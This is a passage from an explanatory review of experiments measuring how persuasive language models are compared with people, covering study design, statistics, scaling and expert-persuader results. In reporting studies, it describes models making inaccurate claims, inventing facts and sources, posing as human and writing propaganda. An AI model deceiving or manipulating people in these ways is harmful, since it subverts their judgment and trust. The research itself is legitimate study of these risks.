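# How persuasive language models are, and how AI ethics and AI safety read the evidence

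## What it means to measure persuasiveness

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to write from a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Since 2023, researchers have tested how much the models can change what people think. In much of this work, they test whether a model changes minds as well as a person does.

Published studies disagree about whether language models are more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies comparing messages by models with messages by people and found almost no average difference. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported that current models were more persuasive than crowd workers, professional canvassers and champion debaters in typed conversation. The later study used newer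 models, but it also measured persuasion differently and compared the models with different people. Readers need to know how such experiments work to judge how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the methods.

Readers also bring different concerns to the results, and much of the difference comes from two research traditions. AI ethics centres on the rights and treatment of the people whom AI systems affect now. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers from the two traditions and found that the ethics work covered algorithmic bias, fairness, data collection without consent and people who have no way to contest an automated decision. A reader from this tradition tends to ask first how a persuasion study treated its participants and whether they had agreed to take part.

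AI safety centres on the risks from increasingly capable systems, including those nobody has yet observed. Its papers in the same comparison dealt with attacks on models, failures in unfamiliar conditions and catastrophic outcomes, such as those that might follow if systems began to improve themselves. From this perspective, a persuasion study looks like a measurement of a capability, and the natural question is how fast that capability is growing.

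AI ethics and AI safety research have little contact. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model grade how much each paper engages with the other field, and it put 95.4% of the papers in the category they call disengagement. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a study of co-authorship across 6,442 papers, found that over 80% of collaborations are within one field. These are tendencies, and a single reader may well ask both questions.

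### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing someone's attitude, belief or action through communication, typically by giving reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's judgment, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. Simon (2026) draws roughly this distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*.

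Other writers define persuasion differently. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) gives a social-science definition that requires only that the influence be intentional, free of coercion and symbolic (usually verbal), so a good deal of trickery can count as persuasion.

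Rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues concede. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and, in the same conversation, shames the client about his body. Philosophers have not agreed on a test for manipulation. One proposed test is whether the influence bypasses the person's reason, but *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that this misses some manipulation and wrongly includes other kinds of influence, because people rely on mental shortcuts all the time and an appeal to one may be harmless. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls rational persuasion generally unproblematic because it respects a person's capacity to reason, but adds that it can still cause harm.

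Most experiments measure persuasion, and their data can't isolate manipulation because ratings taken before and after a conversation record how far a view moved, not what moved it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) calls its measure "persuasive efficacy" because a shift may reflect persuasive and manipulative cues together. To study manipulation, the Google DeepMind team separately counted the manipulative cues in the model's writing, and found that their frequency did not consistently predict whether participants changed their minds. The team also kept the stakes low because they did not think it defensible to inflict real damage on volunteers, which limited their ability to study manipulation where it matters most.

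Ordinary persuasion figures probably still include some deception. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that about a fifth of the claims models made in the experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* were inaccurate. A person who changes her mind because of a false statistic has been given a reason that she could not properly inspect.

### The standard experiment

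Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, with almost 77,000 participants in the United Kingdom, used a design that most of the field follows in some form.

1. Participants read a consent form and receive one political issue at random. They rate their agreement with three statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigns each of them at random to a persuasion group or to a control group.
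3. People in a persuasion group either read a static message, meaning a single text that they cannot answer, or hold a typed conversation with a model that argues for a fixed position. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.
4. Everybody rates the same statements again.
5. The researchers take the average second rating in the persuasion group and subtract the average second rating in the control group.

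Researchers call this difference the persuasive effect and report it in percentage points on the 0–100 scale. They call the participant whose attitude they measure the persuadee.

A study needs a control group even when every persuadee has given a "before" rating, because ratings can change without any persuasion. People misremember their first answer or think harder the second time, and those who gave an extreme rating tend to give a milder one later. The problem is worst when the model always argues against the persuadee's starting position, since drift towards the middle then looks like persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026) used this design for most participants in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, and they warn that their plain before-and-after changes are not clean estimates of the conversation's effect. Random assignment solves this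 because the same drift occurs in both groups, so subtracting the control group's change removes it.

The first rating still has a use. Researchers usually fit an equation of the form

second rating = a + b × first rating + effect × treated + error

where "treated" equals 1 in the persuasion group and 0 in the control group. The first rating absorbs differences between people that existed before the conversation, and so the estimate of the effect becomes more precise.

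The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. An active control group does a comparable activity without the persuasion. In the expert-persuader experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had the control group chat with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic, so that the effect of simply talking to a chatbot cancels out. Akbulut and colleagues had their control group read information cards that already favoured one side, so their effects show what the conversation added to reading the slanted cards. Because the two designs measure different quantities, their effects should not be ranked against each other, even when both are reported in percentage points.

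Two more safeguards are common in this literature. The first is checking whether dropout has biased the results, since random assignment protects the comparison only while people stay in the study. In the expert-persuader experiments, between 3.5% and 5.0% of persuadees left before giving a final answer, and in two of the four studies the rate differed between groups. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore recomputed the models' lead after removing people from the groups with less dropout, in the way least favourable to the models, and a lead remained. The second safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan stating their hypotheses, main outcome and analysis before they collect data. Anyone with a large dataset can find some way of slicing it that yields a striking result, and the plan lets outsiders check which analyses the team chose in advance. All four expert-persuader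 experiments were preregistered, but the follow-up survey months later was not.

### An invented example

Suppose a town is debating whether to close its centre to private cars, and researchers recruit 1,200 residents. They assign 400 to chat with a bot about gardening, 400 to talk with a human persuader who favours the closure and 400 to talk with a model that argues the same case.

| Group | First rating | Second rating | Change | Persuasive effect |
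|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (gardening chat) | 45 | 47 | +2 | – |
| Human persuader | 45 | 52 | +7 | 5 points |
| Model | 45 | 57 | +12 | 10 points |

The control group rose two points without any persuasion, so the model's effect is ten points, not twelve. That is five points more than the effect of the human comparator, the people whose persuasion the researchers compare with the model's.

Another sample of residents would have given slightly different numbers, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. Researchers calculate a 95% interval by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after the equation adjusts for the first rating, the standard error of a difference between two groups of 400 is 20 × √(1/400 + 1/400), or about 1.4 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard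 errors to each side of the model's five-point lead, from 2.2 to 7.8. With only 100 people in each group, it would run from about −0.5 to 10.5. Because that interval includes zero, the researchers could not rule out that the model and the human did equally well.

The 2025 meta-analysis can be read the same way, though it measures effects in standard deviations. It found a difference between models and people of 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If a standard deviation is 20 points, as in the invented town, even the upper end is less than two points. That rules out a large average lead for either side across the pooled studies, though models could still win clearly in some settings and lose in others. No interval covers other kinds of error, such as the possibility that paid survey-takers respond differently from people who never signed up for a survey.

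Percentages and percentage points are easy to confuse in reports of these results. In the 2025 experiments, a prompt that told models to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a basic prompt. Models given the first prompt could accurately be described as 27% more persuasive, though the difference is 2.26 points on a 100-point scale.

### What an average of ten points can hide

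If the control group's ratings do not move, a persuasive effect of ten points among 100 persuadees can arise in very different ways. Everyone might move from 30 to 40, so they all still oppose the proposal. Eighty people might stay at 30 while twenty move to 80, so twenty people change sides. Or everyone might move from 45 to 55, so the whole group goes from opposing the proposal to supporting it.

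Simon illustrates the ten-point figure with a customer who is mildly opposed to beer, talks to the barman, and leaves lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. The example is fair if everyone's views shift a little, but we can't tell from the average alone whether they did.

The measured effect depends on people's initial views too, since someone who already rates a proposal at 90 has little room to move up. Across the 2025 experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points among all participants and 15.2 among those who initially disagreed. A study that recruits mostly opponents will therefore tend to report a larger effect for the same model.

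Researchers can also measure persuasiveness by counting how many people switch sides. In the expert-persuader experiments, 48% of the persuadees who had opposed a position supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with different kinds of human persuaders. Some of these people would presumably have switched anyway, for the same reasons that ratings drift, so the 48% overstates the conversation's effect. The gap of 16.5 percentage points between model and human persuaders is more reliable.

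### Four questions for every study

Studies of persuasion that seem to contradict each other often differ in their comparison group, the length of time they cover, the outcome they measure, or what their participants knew.

A model's measured lead depends on whom it is compared with. In the expert-persuader experiments, models led randomly recruited crowd workers by 8.2 points. The same models, arguing the same issues, led elite debaters by 4.6 points when the debaters had weeks to prepare and could win cash prizes. The 2025 experiments had no human persuaders, so they show how much models persuade people but not whether a person would have done better.

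Most experiments take the second rating within minutes, so they don't measure how long the effect lasts. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues asked some participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect of conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained. In the expert-persuader experiments, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect shrank to 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

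Persuasiveness can be measured by changes in people's attitudes or in their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions under their own names. Conversations with a model raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, which means that in the second study roughly one person in five signed who otherwise would not have. The versions of the model that shifted attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across fifteen experimental conditions and 0.18 across eight. With so few conditions, a moderate relationship could still exist, but nobody can safely predict behaviour from attitude scores.

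Nearly all of these studies obtained informed consent, meaning that participants agreed to take part after learning what the research involved, but what they learned varied. A 2025 consent form mentioned that the study might include a conversation with an AI model. In the expert-persuader experiments, the persuadees consented without learning whether their partner was a person or a machine. In an experiment on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, users did not know that they were in a study at all.

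Measured persuasion also depends on what participants are told about the model. Orchinik and Rand showed some participants a short warning that developers and others can prompt models to persuade, and that such models may present information selectively. The warning reduced attitude change by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%), and adding which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference. They tested this only on political issues, where both sides usually have decent arguments, and they caution that a warning may work differently in conversations about factual beliefs, such as conspiracy theories.

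## Written messages by models and by people

In the first experiments, each participant read one static message, usually about 200 words long, written by either a model or a person, and then gave their view on the issue. The models used have since been replaced several times. Two widely repeated claims come from these experiments, that models persuade about as well as people and that making models bigger will not make them much more persuasive. Later experiments, in which people talk with newer models, have narrowed both claims.

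### Model texts against human texts

In December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues at Stanford and Georgetown tested whether GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could write propaganda (*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 2024). They started from six real articles that journalists and researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Iran or Russia. One article claimed that Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. The team gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from each article, along with three unrelated propaganda pieces as examples of style, and had it write three new articles on each topic. 8,221 American adults each read articles on two of the topics. Their ratings of the main claims of the other four topics served as the control.

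Among people who had not read about a claim, 24.4% agreed with it, compared with 47.4% of those who read the real propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. Two of GPT-3's eighteen articles never made the intended point, and when the researchers dropped them, the difference between GPT-3 and the real propaganda was no longer statistically significant. With better prompts and only the best article on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, above the original propaganda. That figure probably overstates how persuasive GPT-3 would be in practice, because the researchers picked the best articles by how much agreement they had produced, which a propagandist could not know in advance.

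Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Working with AI to persuade*, compared selected GPT-3 messages in favour of COVID-19 vaccination with messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Participants thought the GPT-3 messages were more effective, but said they would rather get health messages from human institutions than from an AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* lists two comparisons from this work, with 802 and 443 participants, both measuring perceived effectiveness, which is how convincing readers think a message is. This can overstate how much the message changes their views.

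*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large test of attitude change on ordinary policy questions, three experiments run in November and December 2022 with 4,829 Americans in total. In the first, on a public smoking ban, messages by GPT-3 raised support by 3.6 points on a 0–100 scale and messages by people raised it by 3.4, compared with a control group that read a neutral text. In the second, on an assault weapons ban, the effects were 1.8 points for GPT-3.5 and 2.4 for people. Neither experiment detected a difference between the model's messages and people's (the 95% intervals for the difference were −1.6 to 2.1 and −1.7 to 0.7). The third covered four other policies, including a carbon tax, and found an effect of 3.2 points for the model's messages, but it included no human messages for comparison.

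About 94% of the people who read a model's message in the weapons experiment thought that a human had written it. Across the first two experiments, readers still rated the model messages' authors as better informed, more logical and less angry than the human authors, while in the weapons experiment they thought the human authors told more vivid stories. The model messages also worked slightly better on people who already leaned towards the policy, so part of the effect came from strengthening existing support.

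In April 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measuring model persuasiveness*, a comparison across model generations. The study had 3,832 participants and covered 56 claims on less polarised subjects, such as rules for space exploration. Each participant rated a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in its favour and rated it again. Three people judged each argument. Among both the small and the large Claude models, each generation scored higher than the one before. Arguments written by people scored highest, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was not statistically significant.

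Anthropic asked each model for arguments in four styles and averaged the results. The most persuasive style overall allowed the model to invent facts and sources. Each model's average score therefore mixes honest arguments with fabricated ones, so the headline comparison doesn't show how persuasive Claude was when it argued honestly.

The study's control condition was also weak. Participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and barely changed their ratings. That result is poor evidence of how much ratings of a contestable claim drift when people rate it a second time. The drift should be similar whoever wrote the argument, so the ranking of the writers is more trustworthy than the size of any one score.

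### Tailoring the message to the reader

Campaigns have long tried to persuade voters by adapting messages to their age, religion or party, and a model can do this at almost no cost. This is an example of personalization, which means giving the persuader information about the person being persuaded. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) used GPT-4, OpenAI's successor to the GPT-3 models, to test personalization on 8,587 Americans. Participants answered questions about ten of their attributes. One group then read a message that GPT-4 had written on the spot using between one and nine of their true attributes. A second group read a message based on false attributes, a third read a generic message, and a control group read nothing.

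Across four issues, tailored messages moved people by 4.8 points and generic ones by 6.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On two of the issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO, tailored messages did significantly worse than generic ones. Giving the model more attributes to tailor to made no reliable difference. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the strongest arguments for a policy may be the same for most people, or that GPT-4's messages relied on crude stereotypes of social groups. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

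The participants had consented to take part in research, but Hackenburg and Margetts instructed the model to pass as human and to keep the reader from noticing the tailoring. They wanted to measure the largest effect a covert campaign might achieve, and they debriefed everyone afterwards.

### Model size and diminishing returns

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the single-message experiments, which compared 24 models to test how persuasiveness changes with size. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training. Twenty-two of the models were open, which means anyone can download them, and had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. The researchers gave all of these the same further training on 10,000 examples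 of following instructions, so that differences between them would come mainly from size. The other two, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were the leading commercial models of the time.

Each model wrote three messages on each of ten US policy issues, for a total of 720. In April and May 2024, 25,982 Americans read one of these messages, a human message or nothing, and then rated the issue. Participants gave no rating beforehand, so the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and political knowledge instead.

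A model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points. The relation between size and effect that the team had planned to estimate was logarithmic:

difference in effect = 1.26 × ln(size of larger model ÷ size of smaller model)

Doubling a model's size adds about 0.9 points (1.26 × 0.69), and multiplying it by ten adds 2.9. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters therefore gives the same gain as going from 70 billion to 700 billion, though the second step adds ten times as many parameters. In direct comparisons, Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

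This curve flattens but has no maximum. Taken literally, it predicts another 2.9 points for a model of 3 trillion parameters over one of 300 billion. The suggestion that persuasiveness is close to a limit rests on a further analysis, not preregistered, in which the researchers fitted several other curves to the same data. A log-logistic curve, which levels off towards a maximum, fitted best. Extended beyond the data, it predicts a gain of less than one point at 3 trillion parameters and 1.25 points at 30 trillion. A power-law curve, which keeps rising, allows a gain of perhaps 5 points. It fitted only somewhat worse. When the researchers predicted each model's result from all the others, the average error was 1.51 for the power law and 1.40 for the log-logistic curve.

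The choice of curve matters most for the largest models, where the data are sparsest. Only two models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, are at the top of the size range, and their developers have not published their sizes. Hackenburg and colleagues assumed 300 billion parameters for each, and when they assumed 1.7 trillion instead, the evidence for levelling off became stronger. But these were also the only models in the main experiment with their developers' own post-training, so they differed from the others in more than size. The 2024 preprint was titled *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*. The published version refers to diminishing returns, which is a safer description of what the experiment found.

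The researchers' explanation for the flattening is that larger models are better at meeting the basic requirements of the assignment. They scored every message on whether its English was readable, whether it was on topic and whether it argued for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 on this "task completion" score were not persuasive, while those between 2.5 and 3 did much better. Length, readability, vocabulary, and moral or emotional language did not predict a model's persuasiveness. When the analysis controlled for task completion, the link between size and persuasion shrank towards zero. The leading models already had perfect scores, so they could not become more persuasive by improving on this measure.

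This explanation fits the data, but the experiment can't establish it. The researchers did not assign task completion at random, and the score may reflect some other, unmeasured quality of larger models. The three yes-or-no checks are also a coarse test of writing that would catch gibberish but not distinguish a competent leaflet from a brilliant one.

Anthropic's finding that persuasiveness rose steadily from one Claude generation to the next can be consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' result, because a new generation usually differs from the last in its training data and post-training as well as its size. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) compares the two findings and suggests that, beyond a certain size, better data or specialised training may matter more than further increases in size. Hackenburg and colleagues did not train their models to persuade, and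 they say that a model with such training might exceed the ceiling of about 12 points that they estimated.

### Who wrote the human texts

A finding that a model matches human writing depends on the human writing.

| Study | Source of the human text | Limits as a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues | Six real covert propaganda articles | Typos and grammatical errors; 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy |
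| Karinshak and colleagues | CDC messages | Competed against GPT-3 messages that people had selected |
| Bai and colleagues | Lay people recruited online, with a $100 prize for the best message | No expertise in persuasion; in the smoking study they wrote 158 words on average, against GPT-3's 189 |
| Anthropic | Three participants per claim, with a bonus for the most persuasive | No expertise in persuasion; writers did not choose which side to defend |
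| Hackenburg and Margetts | None | No comparison with people is possible |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Ten messages by researchers, one per issue | Already shown to be persuasive in an earlier experiment, but only one text per issue |

In the studies by Bai and colleagues and by Anthropic, the models were compared with untrained volunteers who had written a couple of paragraphs for a chance at a bonus. Both teams acknowledge that expert writers might have done better. The propaganda articles are a realistic benchmark for anyone worried about covert campaigns, because such campaigns published them, but they were not well written. Only the ten messages in the model-size experiment had already been shown to persuade readers, and none of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than those messages.

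These studies also weigh heavily in the meta-analysis's pooled estimate, which shows almost no difference between models and people. Seven of its twelve estimates come from single messages, and five of those seven used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The average therefore mostly reflects old models and, in the policy studies, comparisons with amateur writers.

### The limits of a single text

When participants read a static message, researchers know every word they saw, so with random assignment they can attribute a reliable difference between groups to the text itself. Static messages are also quick and inexpensive to test, so one team could compare 24 models in five weeks. Using many texts per condition reduces the risk that one unusually good or bad message decides the result. Bai and colleagues used 50 from each kind of author in the smoking study. In the model-size experiment, the persuasive effect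 varied more between messages (a standard deviation of 3.4 points) than between models of the same size (1.0 point).

The participants, however, were paid to read. Bai and colleagues received 2,096 responses to the smoking study and analysed 1,203, after removing, among others, people who failed an attention check and people who already supported the ban almost completely. A voter scrolling through a feed may not finish the first sentence. These experiments measure a text's effect on people who read it, but a campaign would also need to know how many people will read it.

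Like most of the field, these experiments did not measure lasting change. They also gave each participant only one text on an issue, so they can't show what repetition does. Goldstein and colleagues think repetition could be the greater danger, because a propagandist can use a model to produce many articles that push one story in different words. *Generative propaganda*, a study of a state-backed disinformation site, gives evidence that AI tools increased the number and range of articles the site published.

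Finally, the writer of a static message never has to answer an objection or supply a source. Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from letting people interact with a model, but the much larger conversation experiments of 2025 did find one. Hackenburg and colleagues reported that talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and that the advantage was 52% with the newer GPT-4.5.

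## Live conversations with models and with human persuaders

Most experiments with live conversations use typed chats, and a human persuader has to be at a keyboard for each one, so good human persuaders are expensive to include. The earliest studies used other survey participants as persuaders, while later ones offered prizes for success or recruited people who persuade for a living. The models also changed between studies, so a model with a narrower lead over stronger human persuaders may still be more persuasive than earlier models.

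### GPT-4 against other survey participants

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 people for online debates. Each participant rated a proposition on a five-point scale, debated it with either another person or GPT-4, and rated it again. In half of the conditions, the opponent received personal information about the participant and could use it to tailor arguments. The researchers measured how likely participants were to end up closer to their opponent's side, compared with debates between two people without personal information.

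| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement | 95% interval | Share of unequal comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, no personal information | baseline | – | 50% |
| Person with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4, no personal information | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 64.4% |

The last column expresses the same results in a form that is easier to picture. Take one debate against GPT-4 with personal information and one baseline debate, and see which participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent. Ignore the ties. If GPT-4 and the human opponents were equally persuasive, GPT-4 would win half of these comparisons, which is odds of 1 to 1. Odds that are 81.2% higher are 1.812 to 1. If w is the share that GPT-4 wins, then

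w ÷ (1 − w) = 1.812, so w = 1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 0.644

GPT-4 therefore won 64.4% of the comparisons that had a winner. Neither this figure nor the 81.2% is the share of participants whose minds it changed. The same calculation applied to the ends of the interval gives a range of about 56% to 72% of comparisons won.

GPT-4 had a statistically significant lead over people only when it had personal information. Showing that the information made it more persuasive requires a direct comparison between GPT-4 with the information and GPT-4 without it. The original article reported that this difference was significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) corrected a calculation error and gave a difference in odds of +48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). The data are compatible with a large benefit from personalization and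 with none. Human persuaders who had the information did no better than those who lacked it, and Hackenburg and Margetts had already found no benefit from tailoring single messages.

The human side of this experiment was also weak. The opponents were other participants, with no training in persuasion.

### Persuaders with a bonus to win

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who had a financial incentive to succeed. Participants answered quiz questions while a persuader tried to steer them towards a particular answer. They complied more often with Claude than with the paid humans.

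A quiz question has a correct answer, and someone who does not know it has little reason to resist a confident suggestion, unlike a voter who has opposed a policy for years. The researchers first titled their paper *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, then revised the title to ask under what conditions that is true.

One of their explanations concerns maximizers, words such as "completely" that express the strongest possible conviction. The rate at which persuaders used them explained, statistically, some of the model's advantage. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues checked this explanation in the expert-persuader experiments and found that it did not hold. Their models used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders and were still more persuasive.

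### A chatbot against a video

In July 2026 the Dutch newspaper Metro (*Onderzoek*, or "Research") reported that Cambridge researchers had found chatbots as persuasive as people on immigration. The article names no paper. It describes two groups that talked with an AI model, one that watched a video of a person and one that watched a neutral video.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with that design. The newspaper's July 2026 report therefore describes the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers work at Yale, but the journal version appeared in 2026 in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, which Cambridge University Press publishes. This probably explains how Cambridge came into the story.

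The researchers assigned the 5,198 participants at random. The persuaders argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for reduced in-state tuition at state colleges. The researchers based the chatbot's instructions on training materials for door-to-door canvassers, telling it to listen, show compassion, build rapport and anticipate counter-arguments. In the three-minute video, a teacher talked about excellent students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. The researchers chose the video because it had produced a large effect in an earlier study.

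The chatbot raised support by 0.363 points and the video by 0.349, compared with the neutral video, on an index that averages three five-point questions. These effects equal roughly 9.1 and 8.7 points on a 0–100 scale, because a scale from 1 to 5 spans four points. The difference between them was not significant (P = 0.60). Working back from that P value gives an interval for the chatbot's lead of roughly −1 to +1.7 points on the 0–100 scale, which excludes a large advantage for either.

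Among participants surveyed again five weeks later, the effects were 0.206 for the chatbot and 0.196 for the video, a little over half of the initial effect in each case. The chatbot changed attitudes by the same amount whether the model claimed to be human or identified itself as an AI.

Chen and colleagues worried that a three-minute video gave the human side an advantage, since most campaign advertisements last 30 or 60 seconds. In a second experiment, with 5,267 participants, they used advertisements of that length and a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also added two issues, transgender people's access to restrooms and the minimum wage, on which the persuaders argued the conservative side. The advertisements did slightly better than the chatbot on the five-point scale, by 0.059 points, but the two did equally well when the researchers counted only whether people supported the policy.

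A video cannot answer questions, so neither experiment shows how the chatbot would have done against a person in conversation. The comparison does match what campaigns buy, though. Results have since shifted in the models' favour. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), with 19,145 participants, found that newer models outperformed campaign advertisements.

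### What the pooled studies can explain

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the three sets of conversations described so far. It found a pooled difference between models and people of 0.02 standard deviations, but the results varied widely. An estimated 76% or so of the variation between them goes beyond what chance would produce in samples of these sizes. The average therefore doesn't describe any particular study very well, and it is more useful to ask what separates the high results from the low ones.

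The meta-analysis tested three possible explanations for the differences between studies: which family of models a study used, whether people read a single text or had a conversation, and what the subject was. None made a significant difference when tested alone, but one equation that included all three accounted for about 82% of the variation between studies. In that equation, conversations favoured models over people by 0.49 standard deviations more than single texts did. Relative to people, models did worse on political subjects than on health, by 0.22 standard deviations, and Claude did worse than GPT-4, by 0.24.

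These estimates are fragile. The equation has six coefficients and the dataset has only twelve results, so the authors warn that it may be fitting the quirks of a few studies. It also implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The three factors hardly varied independently. None of the studies tested GPT-3 in a conversation, Claude in a single text, or any model in a conversation about health.

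The equation also doesn't account for how strong the human competition was. For political conversations, its coefficients put GPT-4 0.22 standard deviations ahead of people and Claude 0.02 behind. The GPT-4 figure comes from Salvi's debates, where the opponents were other participants, while the Claude figure comes from Chen's experiments, where the competition was a video with a proven record and a set of real campaign advertisements. The gap between the two models may therefore be due to their different opponents.

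The search for studies ended in May 2025. The studies of expert persuaders described below all came later, so the pooled result can't show whether current models are more persuasive than experts.

### Experienced debaters in front of judges

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran 100 Oxford-style debates between Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, and 20 experienced debaters. In this format, two sides argue for and against a motion in front of an audience. Five independent raters read an anonymised version of each six-turn debate, chose a winner and scored the performance on 11 qualities.

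The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 contestants on average score. It could be slightly better or slightly worse than the typical opponent, because even 500 separate verdicts would leave a margin of error of more than four percentage points on either side. The raters generally scored the model higher than the human contestants on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, and about the same on most matters of substance, including evidence and originality.

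The raters were spectators judging who had argued better, whereas in the other conversation experiments the person being persuaded takes part in the conversation. The raters' own views tended to move towards the side they had picked as the winner, whether a person or the model had argued it. But that doesn't show that the better argument moved them, since people may also pick the side they were already drifting towards.

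Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so it was well behind the best models by the time the paper appeared. Its draw with experienced debaters is more impressive than a draw by a current model would be.

### Five groups of expert and ordinary persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues went further in looking for people who could out-persuade a model. They released their results in June 2026 as *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. The revised version adds a follow-up survey and is titled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which limits the claim to typed conversation.

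The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. In three of them, the persuadees discussed one of ten UK policy proposals for a median of 14 minutes. The team used six models in all, from ChatGPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and told them to rely on facts and evidence, the approach that had worked best in the 2025 experiments.

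| Human persuaders | Background | Pay and preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | UK crowd workers | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top 10% | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Staff of a fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
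| 87 selected laypeople | Best performers in a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, the same prizes, about £8 bonus per conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in major international competitions, including 4 world champions | £30 an hour, the same prizes, about £8.50 bonus per conversation, three weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 coached elite debaters | Debaters from the group above who returned | The same terms, about £10 bonus per conversation, 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

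In the tournament's four rounds, 1,154 crowd workers held 9,475 conversations, and the team invited roughly the best tenth to the main experiment. These amateurs did about as well as the professional canvassers. The canvassers may have been less persuasive in text chat than in spoken conversation, but the result also suggests that the tournament found skilled persuaders.

The team calculated the bonus per conversation as £15 multiplied by the persuader's effectiveness relative to the models. Debaters earned about £8.50 on average, so they achieved a little under 60% of the models' effect. They also had the unusual advantage of voting on which policy positions everybody would argue for.

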